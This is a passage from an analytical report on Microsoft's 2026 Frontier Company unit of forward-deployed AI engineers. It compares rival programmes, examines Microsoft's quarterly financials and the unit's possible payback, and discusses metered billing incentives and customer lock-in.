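EY, the accounting and consulting firm, is both a Microsoft customer and one of the partners that will help deliver the new unit's work. It gave Copilot to 150,000 employees and reported a 15% productivity gain, according to Microsoft's review. *Will Microsoft's "Frontier Firms" Serve as Models for AI Utilization?* (Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes an event in Microsoft's AI tour at which EY's use of Copilot was credited with saving 2.5 million hours and $250 million.

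The 2.5 million hours and the 15% productivity gain can't both describe a year's time saving for all 150,000 people. The first is about 17 hours each, while 15% of an 1,800-hour working year is 270 hours. The 2.5 million hours may cover only a few weeks, or an early stage when fewer people had Copilot, or "productivity" may mean something other than time. The $250 million is exactly $100 an hour, which suggests that somebody multiplied the hours by a standard rate. As with the NHS, that gives the value of the time, not the money EY kept.

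Microsoft says it has a robust forward-deployed engineering partnership with EY, but its launch post gives no staff numbers, budget or results for their joint work. PwC says a little more about why clients want such help, describing clients who are ambitious but don't know where to start or how to get from experiments to real use. PwC is one of the firms Althoff relies on to reach customers, but its description is at odds with his statement that they have moved "well beyond experimentation".

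### The rival programmes

Microsoft's competitors have made the same diagnosis. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, announced its unit on 30 June 2026, two days before Microsoft, as Foley noted. OpenAI and Anthropic had already set up companies for the same purpose with outside investors. The table draws on CRN and on The Decoder's *Microsoft launches $2.5 billion "Frontier Company" to embed 6,000 AI engineers*. A dash marks a detail that neither source gives.

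| Programme | Staff | Money | Customers | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Frontier Company | 6,000 engineers and industry experts | $2.5 billion | All markets, with the help of partners | Microsoft's, OpenAI's, Anthropic's, open-source and specialised |
| OpenAI Deployment Company | About 150 engineers | Over $4 billion | Businesses, also through consulting firms | OpenAI's |
| Anthropic's venture with Blackstone, Goldman Sachs and others | – | $1.5 billion | Mid-sized companies without the staff for AI projects | Anthropic's |
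| AWS | "Thousands" of engineers | $1 billion | AWS customers, directly or through partners | – |

OpenAI's $4 billion and Microsoft's $2.5 billion aren't comparable. OpenAI's money is capital for a company that plans to grow. It comes to about $27 million for each of its 150 engineers, so it can't be a salary budget. Microsoft is spending its money on a unit that largely exists already. The staff numbers aren't comparable either, because Microsoft's 6,000 include industry experts and perhaps salespeople. A customer would learn more from how many engineers it will get, how experienced they are and how long they will stay.

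Anthropic chose mid-sized companies as customers. These may have no AI specialists, so outside engineers could make a bigger difference there than at Unilever or Siemens. They also have fewer old systems than large companies, but less money to keep the engineers if the work takes longer than planned.

The Decoder points out that OpenAI and Anthropic install only their own models, while Althoff presents Microsoft as the neutral choice. This is an advantage for a customer that wants to send simple work to a cheap model from another developer. But The Decoder saw some irony in Microsoft, of all companies, warning against lock-in. Lane Shelton of Directions on Microsoft told Foley that an embedded engineer's work amounts to "Microsoft's roadmap being installed as your architecture", and that customers should understand this before their next renewal.

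AWS has been the most open about who keeps what the engineers learn. It offers projects run by its own engineers, projects run by mixed teams, and projects led by a partner with support from AWS engineers. CRN reports that in partner-led projects, the partner owns the tests, the tools for running agents and a record of the design choices, and can reuse tools from the first project in later ones. AWS says this gives partners a method that "compounds with every engagement". This benefits the partner, but it is unclear how much the second customer will benefit from the first customer's experience. Althoff left the same question open about Microsoft's engineers.

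Capgemini has invested in OpenAI's venture and is also one of Microsoft's partners. McKinsey, whose survey linked large gains from AI to redesigned workflows, has invested in OpenAI's venture too, so it has a financial interest in companies paying for that kind of redesign. CRN and The Decoder wrote about these programmes around the time of Microsoft's launch, too early to report results. A fair comparison would need customers with similar problems, because a programme with better engineers could still have worse results if it took on harder projects.

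### Whether work at customers changes the products

Arnaud Fournier, chief technology officer of OpenAI's Deployment Company, gives the clearest account of how field work might improve AI. According to The Decoder, he says that work at client sites helps OpenAI spot weaknesses in its models and pass improvements back to its researchers. This is plausible because an engineer at an insurer sees the model fail on real claims, while a researcher usually sees it fail on tests that other researchers wrote. OpenAI can also retrain the model, which an engineer from a consulting firm can't do. But The Decoder gives no example of a weakness that OpenAI found and fixed this way.

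Fournier's loop also makes the confidentiality problem more serious. To show researchers exactly how a model failed, the engineer needs the case it failed on, which belongs to the client. The engineer could invent a similar case, but a subtle failure may not appear in a simplified version.

The most concrete product change comes from Microsoft's work with LSEG, before Frontier Company existed. LSEG was planning a directory in Teams to let people at different firms find and contact one another. Banks and brokers have to control and record what their staff tell people at other firms, and LSEG told A-Team Insight that Microsoft was making "platform-level changes" to Teams so that these conversations could comply with the rules. Other regulated firms could benefit from such changes without hiring Microsoft's engineers. Althoff suggested this kind of benefit when he said Microsoft would improve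 its products if customers needed it to.

The LSEG case is still weak evidence for the new unit. According to Chambers in *LSEG-Microsoft partnership unlocks new capabilities for finance*, the companies had already set out to develop technology for the whole financial industry when their partnership began in 2023. Microsoft would probably listen to a customer that had committed $2.8 billion even without engineers on site. A better example would be a fault that an engineer found at a smaller customer and that Microsoft then fixed for everyone.

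### Frontier Company since its launch

Four days after the launch, Microsoft announced about 4,800 job cuts, mostly in its Xbox business and commercial sales, according to Foley. The company was shrinking part of its sales force while promising customers more people on site. This fits the view that the unit is partly a reorganisation, but it doesn't show how good the people sent to customers will be.

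On 10 November, IBM and Microsoft announced Imagine Enterprise, a platform for building and running industry-specific agents (IBM, 2026). Qualifying projects will get support from forward-deployed engineers. IBM's consultants give Microsoft another way to reach customers, but the announcement only covers what the companies will offer, and there are no results yet.

A week later, Microsoft held Ignite, its annual business technology conference. Microsoft's own summary (2026) describes new Copilot products, including shared workspaces for people and agents and an agent called Autopilot that can keep working on a project without a prompt at every step. InfoQ's *Recap of Microsoft Ignite 2026* (2026) also lists new cost controls and a "continuous improvement loop" in Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI systems. Hinchcliffe (2026) writes in *Microsoft Wants to Run the Agentic Enterprise*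 that Foundry's new tools let customers write private tests, monitor their agents in real use, and use the results to adjust the agents or train some models.

That closely resembles the learning loop Nadella described in June. Some of the tools may have grown out of the 330 trial projects, and if so, they would be the best example yet of field work improving a product. Microsoft could easily show this by naming the problem and the customer. Large features often take longer than the four and a half months between the launch and Ignite, so product teams had probably started work on the tools before the unit had its name.

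Hinchcliffe also reports that the advertising group Publicis is testing Microsoft's tools on real client work, and this test may eventually produce a result. He advises technology chiefs to check that they could move their tests, instructions and records to another supplier and keep operating. He thinks a working trial of such a move is stronger evidence of ownership than a technical connection to other companies' software.

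In early December, five months after the launch, Microsoft's page for the unit still had comments from six customers, including BMW, McKesson and Northern Trust, but no measured results, baselines or costs. Land O'Lakes and Unilever weren't on it. Most projects can't pay back their set-up costs in five months, so the lack of ROI figures is understandable. But Microsoft could already have published what each customer was trying to improve and where it started, which will only be convincing if it's done before the results are in.

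## What Microsoft's accounts say about its own return

Microsoft has published few figures on what its customers earn from AI, but it must report its own revenue, spending and profit every quarter. The reports for 2026 show that $2.5 billion is a small sum for the company and more of its income now depends on how much AI its customers use. Growth in its services revenue had slowed to 4% by September, so if Frontier Company is earning a return, it is probably coming from sales of cloud services and Copilot.

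### Five days of capital spending

Microsoft (2026) reported the March figures below on its April earnings call and the June figures in July. The September figures come from the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Services revenue for all but the latest quarter comes from Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026), filed in September with the American securities regulator. The latest quarter's services revenue is calculated from the 4% growth Microsoft reported.

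| 2026 quarter ending in | March | June | September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending | $31.9 billion | $41.0 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Cash from operations | $46.7 billion | $55.4 billion | $58.0 billion |
| Free cash flow | $15.8 billion | $19.6 billion | $18.6 billion |
| Microsoft Cloud revenue | $54.5 billion | $59.3 billion | $63.9 billion |
| Microsoft Cloud gross margin | 66% | 65% | 66% |
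| Paid Microsoft 365 Copilot seats | Over 20 million | Over 30 million | No new total |
| Services revenue | $2.09 billion | $2.11 billion | About $2.10 billion |

Capital spending is money spent on things that last for years, mainly data centres and the chips inside them. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after Microsoft has paid for property and equipment. It is more than cash from operations minus capital spending, because capital spending also includes the full value of some leases that Microsoft pays for gradually. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service.

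Press reports mostly match these figures. Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*, gives the same capital spending for September. Quartz reported $2.1 billion for services in the March quarter, which is the filing's $2,087 million rounded.

At the September rate, Microsoft spends $2.5 billion on data centres and equipment about every five days, so the unit matters to Microsoft mainly for how it could help the larger investment. Microsoft's capital spending was $118 billion in nine months, and it expects about $170 billion for all of 2026. About three-quarters of the September spending went on short-lived assets, mainly processors, whose cost Microsoft has to recover quickly.

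Microsoft doesn't publish a return on this spending. In July an analyst at Goldman Sachs asked Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, how the ROI on Microsoft's capital spending compared with a year earlier. Hood replied that her way of calculating it hadn't changed and that she had grown more confident, but she gave no percentage. In April she had said that the AI business was bringing in revenue at a rate of more than $37 billion a year, up 123%. That revenue can't be compared directly with capital spending, because much of the equipment also serves other work and will last for years. Like many of Microsoft's customers, its shareholders have good figures for adoption and revenue but no ROI for AI.

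Microsoft as a whole made an operating profit of $45.9 billion in the September quarter, half of its revenue, according to its *FY27 Q1* press release.

### Copilot seats and the people who could have one

Paid Copilot seats rose by roughly 10 million, from over 20 million in April to over 30 million in July. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) states that Copilot "grew 20 million paid users last quarter", which is about twice that increase and close to the April total.

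In her prepared remarks on the three calls, Hood gave the growth of Microsoft's total base of paid business seats but not its size, so the remarks don't show what share of business users have a paid Copilot. That share must have risen by nearly half in the three months between the April and July calls, though, because Copilot seats grew by about half in that time, while the total base grew 6% in a year.

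Nadella gave no new total in October. Wheatley wrote that the number of people using Copilot had jumped 50% in a quarter, but Nadella's figure was for daily users, which can rise without new sales if existing users open Copilot more often. Customers had already paid for their seats, so a rise in daily users is still better news for them than another rise in seats would have been.

Seat counts will also become harder to interpret because Microsoft now sells Copilot as part of E7, the $99 bundle, which had reached millions of paid seats by October. A company may buy E7 for its security tools or for Agent 365, but each seat includes Copilot even if the employee didn't want it.

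The base of business users grew 5% in the September quarter, down from 7% in the June quarter (restated to include GitHub seats). Hood attributed part of the slowdown to weaker sales of some standard office subscriptions. With fewer new business users to sell to, Microsoft relies more on increasing revenue from each existing one, through more expensive bundles and metered use.

### Do customers pay for the engineers?

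Any fees for the engineers would most likely appear in Microsoft's services line, which covers consulting and technical support. The line brought in $8.26 billion in the year to June, 6% more than the year before. In September Microsoft renamed it from "Enterprise and partner services" to "Frontier and support services", but described it as "otherwise unchanged".

The line grew 4% in the September quarter, the unit's first, and Microsoft credited the growth to support. It had given the same explanation for a 7% rise in the March quarter. In the September quarter of 2025, Microsoft reported that a decline in Industry Solutions, as the consulting part was then called, had partly offset the growth in support. Hood expects low to mid single-digit growth in the December quarter as well.

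If Microsoft charged customers $300,000 a year for each of the unit's 6,000 people, it would bring in $450 million a quarter, more than a fifth of the revenue line. That line grew by only about $80 million from a year earlier, so Microsoft can't have added fees on anything like that scale. But many of these people were already working with customers, and Microsoft may already have been charging for some of them.

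These figures are consistent with Microsoft providing engineers for free, providing them at a discount, or selling ordinary consulting under a new name. They rule out a fast-growing consulting business, and Hood's forecast suggests that Microsoft doesn't expect one soon.

Lane Shelton of Directions on Microsoft described the deployment to Foley as free, but that was his reading of the business model, and he didn't cite a price list or a contract. Nadella didn't mention fees when he described the unit in July. So it isn't established that customers get the engineers free, and the terms may well differ between customers. For example, a bank that commits to a large cloud contract could get a team at no extra charge, while a smaller company pays by the day. The bank would still be paying for the engineers indirectly, through the spending it had promised.

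### The July job cuts

On 6 July Microsoft announced cuts of about 4,800 jobs, roughly 2% of its workforce, mostly in Xbox and commercial sales. Foley adds that about 30% of some 8,750 eligible American employees, around 2,600 people, had also accepted voluntary retirement. In October Hood included the cost of another voluntary exit offer in her forecast.

Little evidence connects the 4,800 job cuts with the 6,000 people in the unit. Microsoft was filling the unit partly through internal moves, but it didn't say how many salespeople moved there instead of leaving. Before the announcement, Foley had expected the cuts to reach consulting, where many of the unit's people come from. She didn't say in her later update whether they did.

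The cuts make it less likely that the unit was a net addition to Microsoft's staff, since total headcount in July was 2% lower than a year earlier. They give almost no indication of how experienced a particular customer's engineers will be. If the salespeople who left knew that customer well, the new team may have to learn some of what they knew.

### Shelton's reading: the meters are the payback

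Shelton thinks Microsoft is repeating what it did when companies moved their computer systems to Azure, its cloud service. Moving programs and data off a company's own servers is a difficult one-off job. If Microsoft helps, it bears a cost at the start, then charges the company every month for computing and storage. With AI, engineers help build the agents, and Microsoft earns consumption revenue, which grows as customers use more of a metered service.

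Microsoft's remarks give this reading considerable support. On the October call, an analyst asked whether metered use of Microsoft 365 would take off without sales effort, as it had on GitHub, or whether it would take a lot of work "to get those meters spinning". Nadella expected it to be faster for programming, where people are used to paying by use. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Hood, the finance chief, named Frontier Company, along with changes in how Microsoft sells, as a way to teach customers about licences and consumption pricing, which gives the unit's engineers a part in selling metered use.

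Both executives added that they didn't want customers to overspend. Nadella said "token-maxxing" served nobody's purpose, and Hood wanted customers to understand when metered use was giving them value.

GitHub shows why Microsoft would want to bill more products by usage. Under a flat fee, growing use of GitHub Copilot raised Microsoft's costs but not its revenue, which was pulling down margins. After the change to usage billing in June, Hood said that margins had improved through the quarter and that GitHub Copilot consumption had helped Azure beat expectations. By October, use of paid credits for GitHub's agentic features had more than doubled.

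The change also reversed an incentive, because a supplier that charges a flat fee saves money when its customers' agents use fewer tokens, while one that charges by usage earns more when they use more.

### Earning back $2.5 billion

To find how much additional cloud revenue would recover the $2.5 billion, or about $417,000 for each person in the unit, divide by the gross margin:

Extra revenue needed = $2.5 billion ÷ 0.66 ≈ $3.8 billion

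That is about $631,000 of cloud sales for each person in the unit. Spread over three years, the total is $316 million a quarter, or half a percent of Microsoft's current quarterly cloud revenue.

The 66% is an average for the whole of Microsoft Cloud, which includes office software as well as computing. Hood has repeatedly said that Azure's growing share of sales is lowering the average, so Azure's own margin is presumably below 66%. Microsoft doesn't disclose Azure's margin, as eWeek's *Microsoft to Report Azure Revenue Quarterly, but Margins Remain Undisclosed* points out. The other margins in this table are therefore only illustrations.

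| Gross margin on the extra sales | Extra revenue needed | Per person in the unit | Per quarter over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | $3.8 billion | $631,000 | $316 million |
| 50% | $5.0 billion | $833,000 | $417 million |
| 40% | $6.3 billion | $1.04 million | $521 million |

Even the last of these looks manageable for a business whose quarterly revenue grew by $4.6 billion between June and September. If the unit had only the trial run's 164 customers, each would have to spend an extra $23 million in total at the 66% margin. If it had 1,000 customers, each would have to spend an extra $3.8 million.

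The revenue must also be additional to what Microsoft would have earned without the unit, which is the harder condition to meet. Large companies were already increasing their use of Azure. If half of the growth at the unit's customers would have happened anyway, revenue from those customers would have to grow by $7.6 billion for Microsoft to break even at the 66% margin.

Microsoft also can't yet supply all the computing its customers want, as Hood said in October. An agent built for Unilever may therefore run on chips that Microsoft could have rented to somebody else, in which case Microsoft gains much less from the project than Unilever pays.

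Nadella might still prefer revenue from companies like Unilever. He said he wanted a broad business and not "four customers who buy a lot of capacity from you", and an analyst on the same call said OpenAI alone accounted for 11% of Microsoft's quarterly revenue. Thousands of ordinary companies using agents every day would provide steadier income than a few AI developers that could move their contracts elsewhere. The calculation above leaves out the value of that steadiness, which may be a large part of what Microsoft hopes to gain.

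Outsiders are unlikely to see the payback in the accounts even if it happens. Hood forecasts total revenue of $96 billion to $97.1 billion for the December quarter, and the $316 million would be less than a third of the $1.1 billion difference between those figures.

### Where Microsoft gains and the customer doesn't

Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on metered Microsoft services to run an agent that saves it $800,000 a year in cash. Before set-up costs, the customer loses $200,000 a year, while Microsoft makes a gross profit of $660,000.

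The engineers then find cheaper models for the routine steps and cut the bill to $400,000. The customer now gains $400,000 a year. If Microsoft's margin stays the same, its gross profit falls to $264,000, and the customer would have to run two and a half times as much work to restore that profit to its previous level.

That could easily happen, because a company with one profitable agent has a good reason to build more. A company that keeps losing money on an agent will probably switch it off, or at least resist the next price rise. Over several years, Microsoft does best when projects succeed and spread. The conflict is greatest in the short run, when usage is already rising but the customer doesn't yet know whether the agent is profitable. It is also worse if Microsoft judges its engineers by the consumption they bring in, which a customer can ask about before the team arrives.

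The shortage of computing capacity eases the conflict for now. If Microsoft can sell every hour of chip time it has, helping one customer use less costs it little, because another customer will buy the rest. Hood said in July that efficiency gains were "quickly monetized" for this reason. But Microsoft is spending heavily to end the shortage, and once it has spare capacity, it will sell fewer tokens whenever an engineer helps a customer use less.

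Hood described using a wider range of models as a way to improve Microsoft's margins. So a customer that moves from an expensive outside model to one of Microsoft's may pay less while Microsoft keeps more of each dollar.

Default settings also matter, especially for small companies that don't have an engineer sent to them. Millward reports that Microsoft was to switch on usage billing by default from 1 December for Copilot Business, which it sells to firms with up to 300 seats. The default limit is 4,000 credits per user per month, and the firm's IT provider can set it to zero. A limit is much better than an open-ended bill, but a default of zero would have made each firm decide whether the extra use was worth paying for.

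### A free choice of model on Microsoft's platform

Shelton warned that embedded engineers designing a customer's AI systems would naturally build on the products Microsoft sells and plans to sell.

Microsoft generally answers worries about lock-in by saying that customers can use any model. Nadella made this argument at length in July, though not in reply to Shelton. He advised companies to keep the harness (the software that runs a model and gives it tools, memory and context) separate from the model, so that any model is "swappable". This does protect customers if a developer raises its prices or withdraws a model.

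On the same call, an analyst from UBS asked how Microsoft would benefit if customers moved to open and custom models. Hood answered that demand for Azure was growing whichever model customers chose, and that the platform could deliver any model. Microsoft is thus letting customers change the part of the system that matters least to its own income.

Unilever is an example. Nadella said in October that the company had automated its order-taking and its handling of disputes over trade coupons. It had started with a frontier model, then replaced it with a Microsoft model trained on records of the system's earlier work. Unilever did change models, as promised, but it now depends on Microsoft for the model as well as the platform. The new system may be cheaper and better.

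Changing the model leaves several other kinds of dependence in place:

- **Cloud.** The agents and their data run on Azure, and moving them means rebuilding connections and testing everything again.
- **Harness.** Microsoft now offers customers the harness behind its own Copilot, which it manages for them. They can change the model inside it, but the harness remains Microsoft's.
- **Context.** Nearly 60,000 customers use Microsoft's IQ products to give agents information from their emails, documents and databases. A company may own all of that information and still lack another system that organises it in the same way.
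- **Control.** Agent 365 has more than 50 million agents on its register. A company that leaves has to rebuild the permissions and monitoring for each one it keeps.
- **Knowledge.** If Microsoft's engineers designed the system and still run it, the customer's staff may not understand it well enough to move it.

An agent that uses PostgreSQL, an open-source database that other cloud companies also offer, will be easier to move to another cloud than one that relies on a service only Microsoft sells. Any other large supplier would create some dependence too, and building everything in-house would leave a company relying on the few employees who understood it.

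According to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft finally puts a dollar figure on Azure*, the European Commission reached a preliminary view in June that Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, should be a "gatekeeper", a status under the EU's Digital Markets Act for platforms that other businesses depend on. In September, Constantin expected a final decision by the end of the year. Designation might make it easier to leave Azure, but a customer would still need people who knew how its agents worked.
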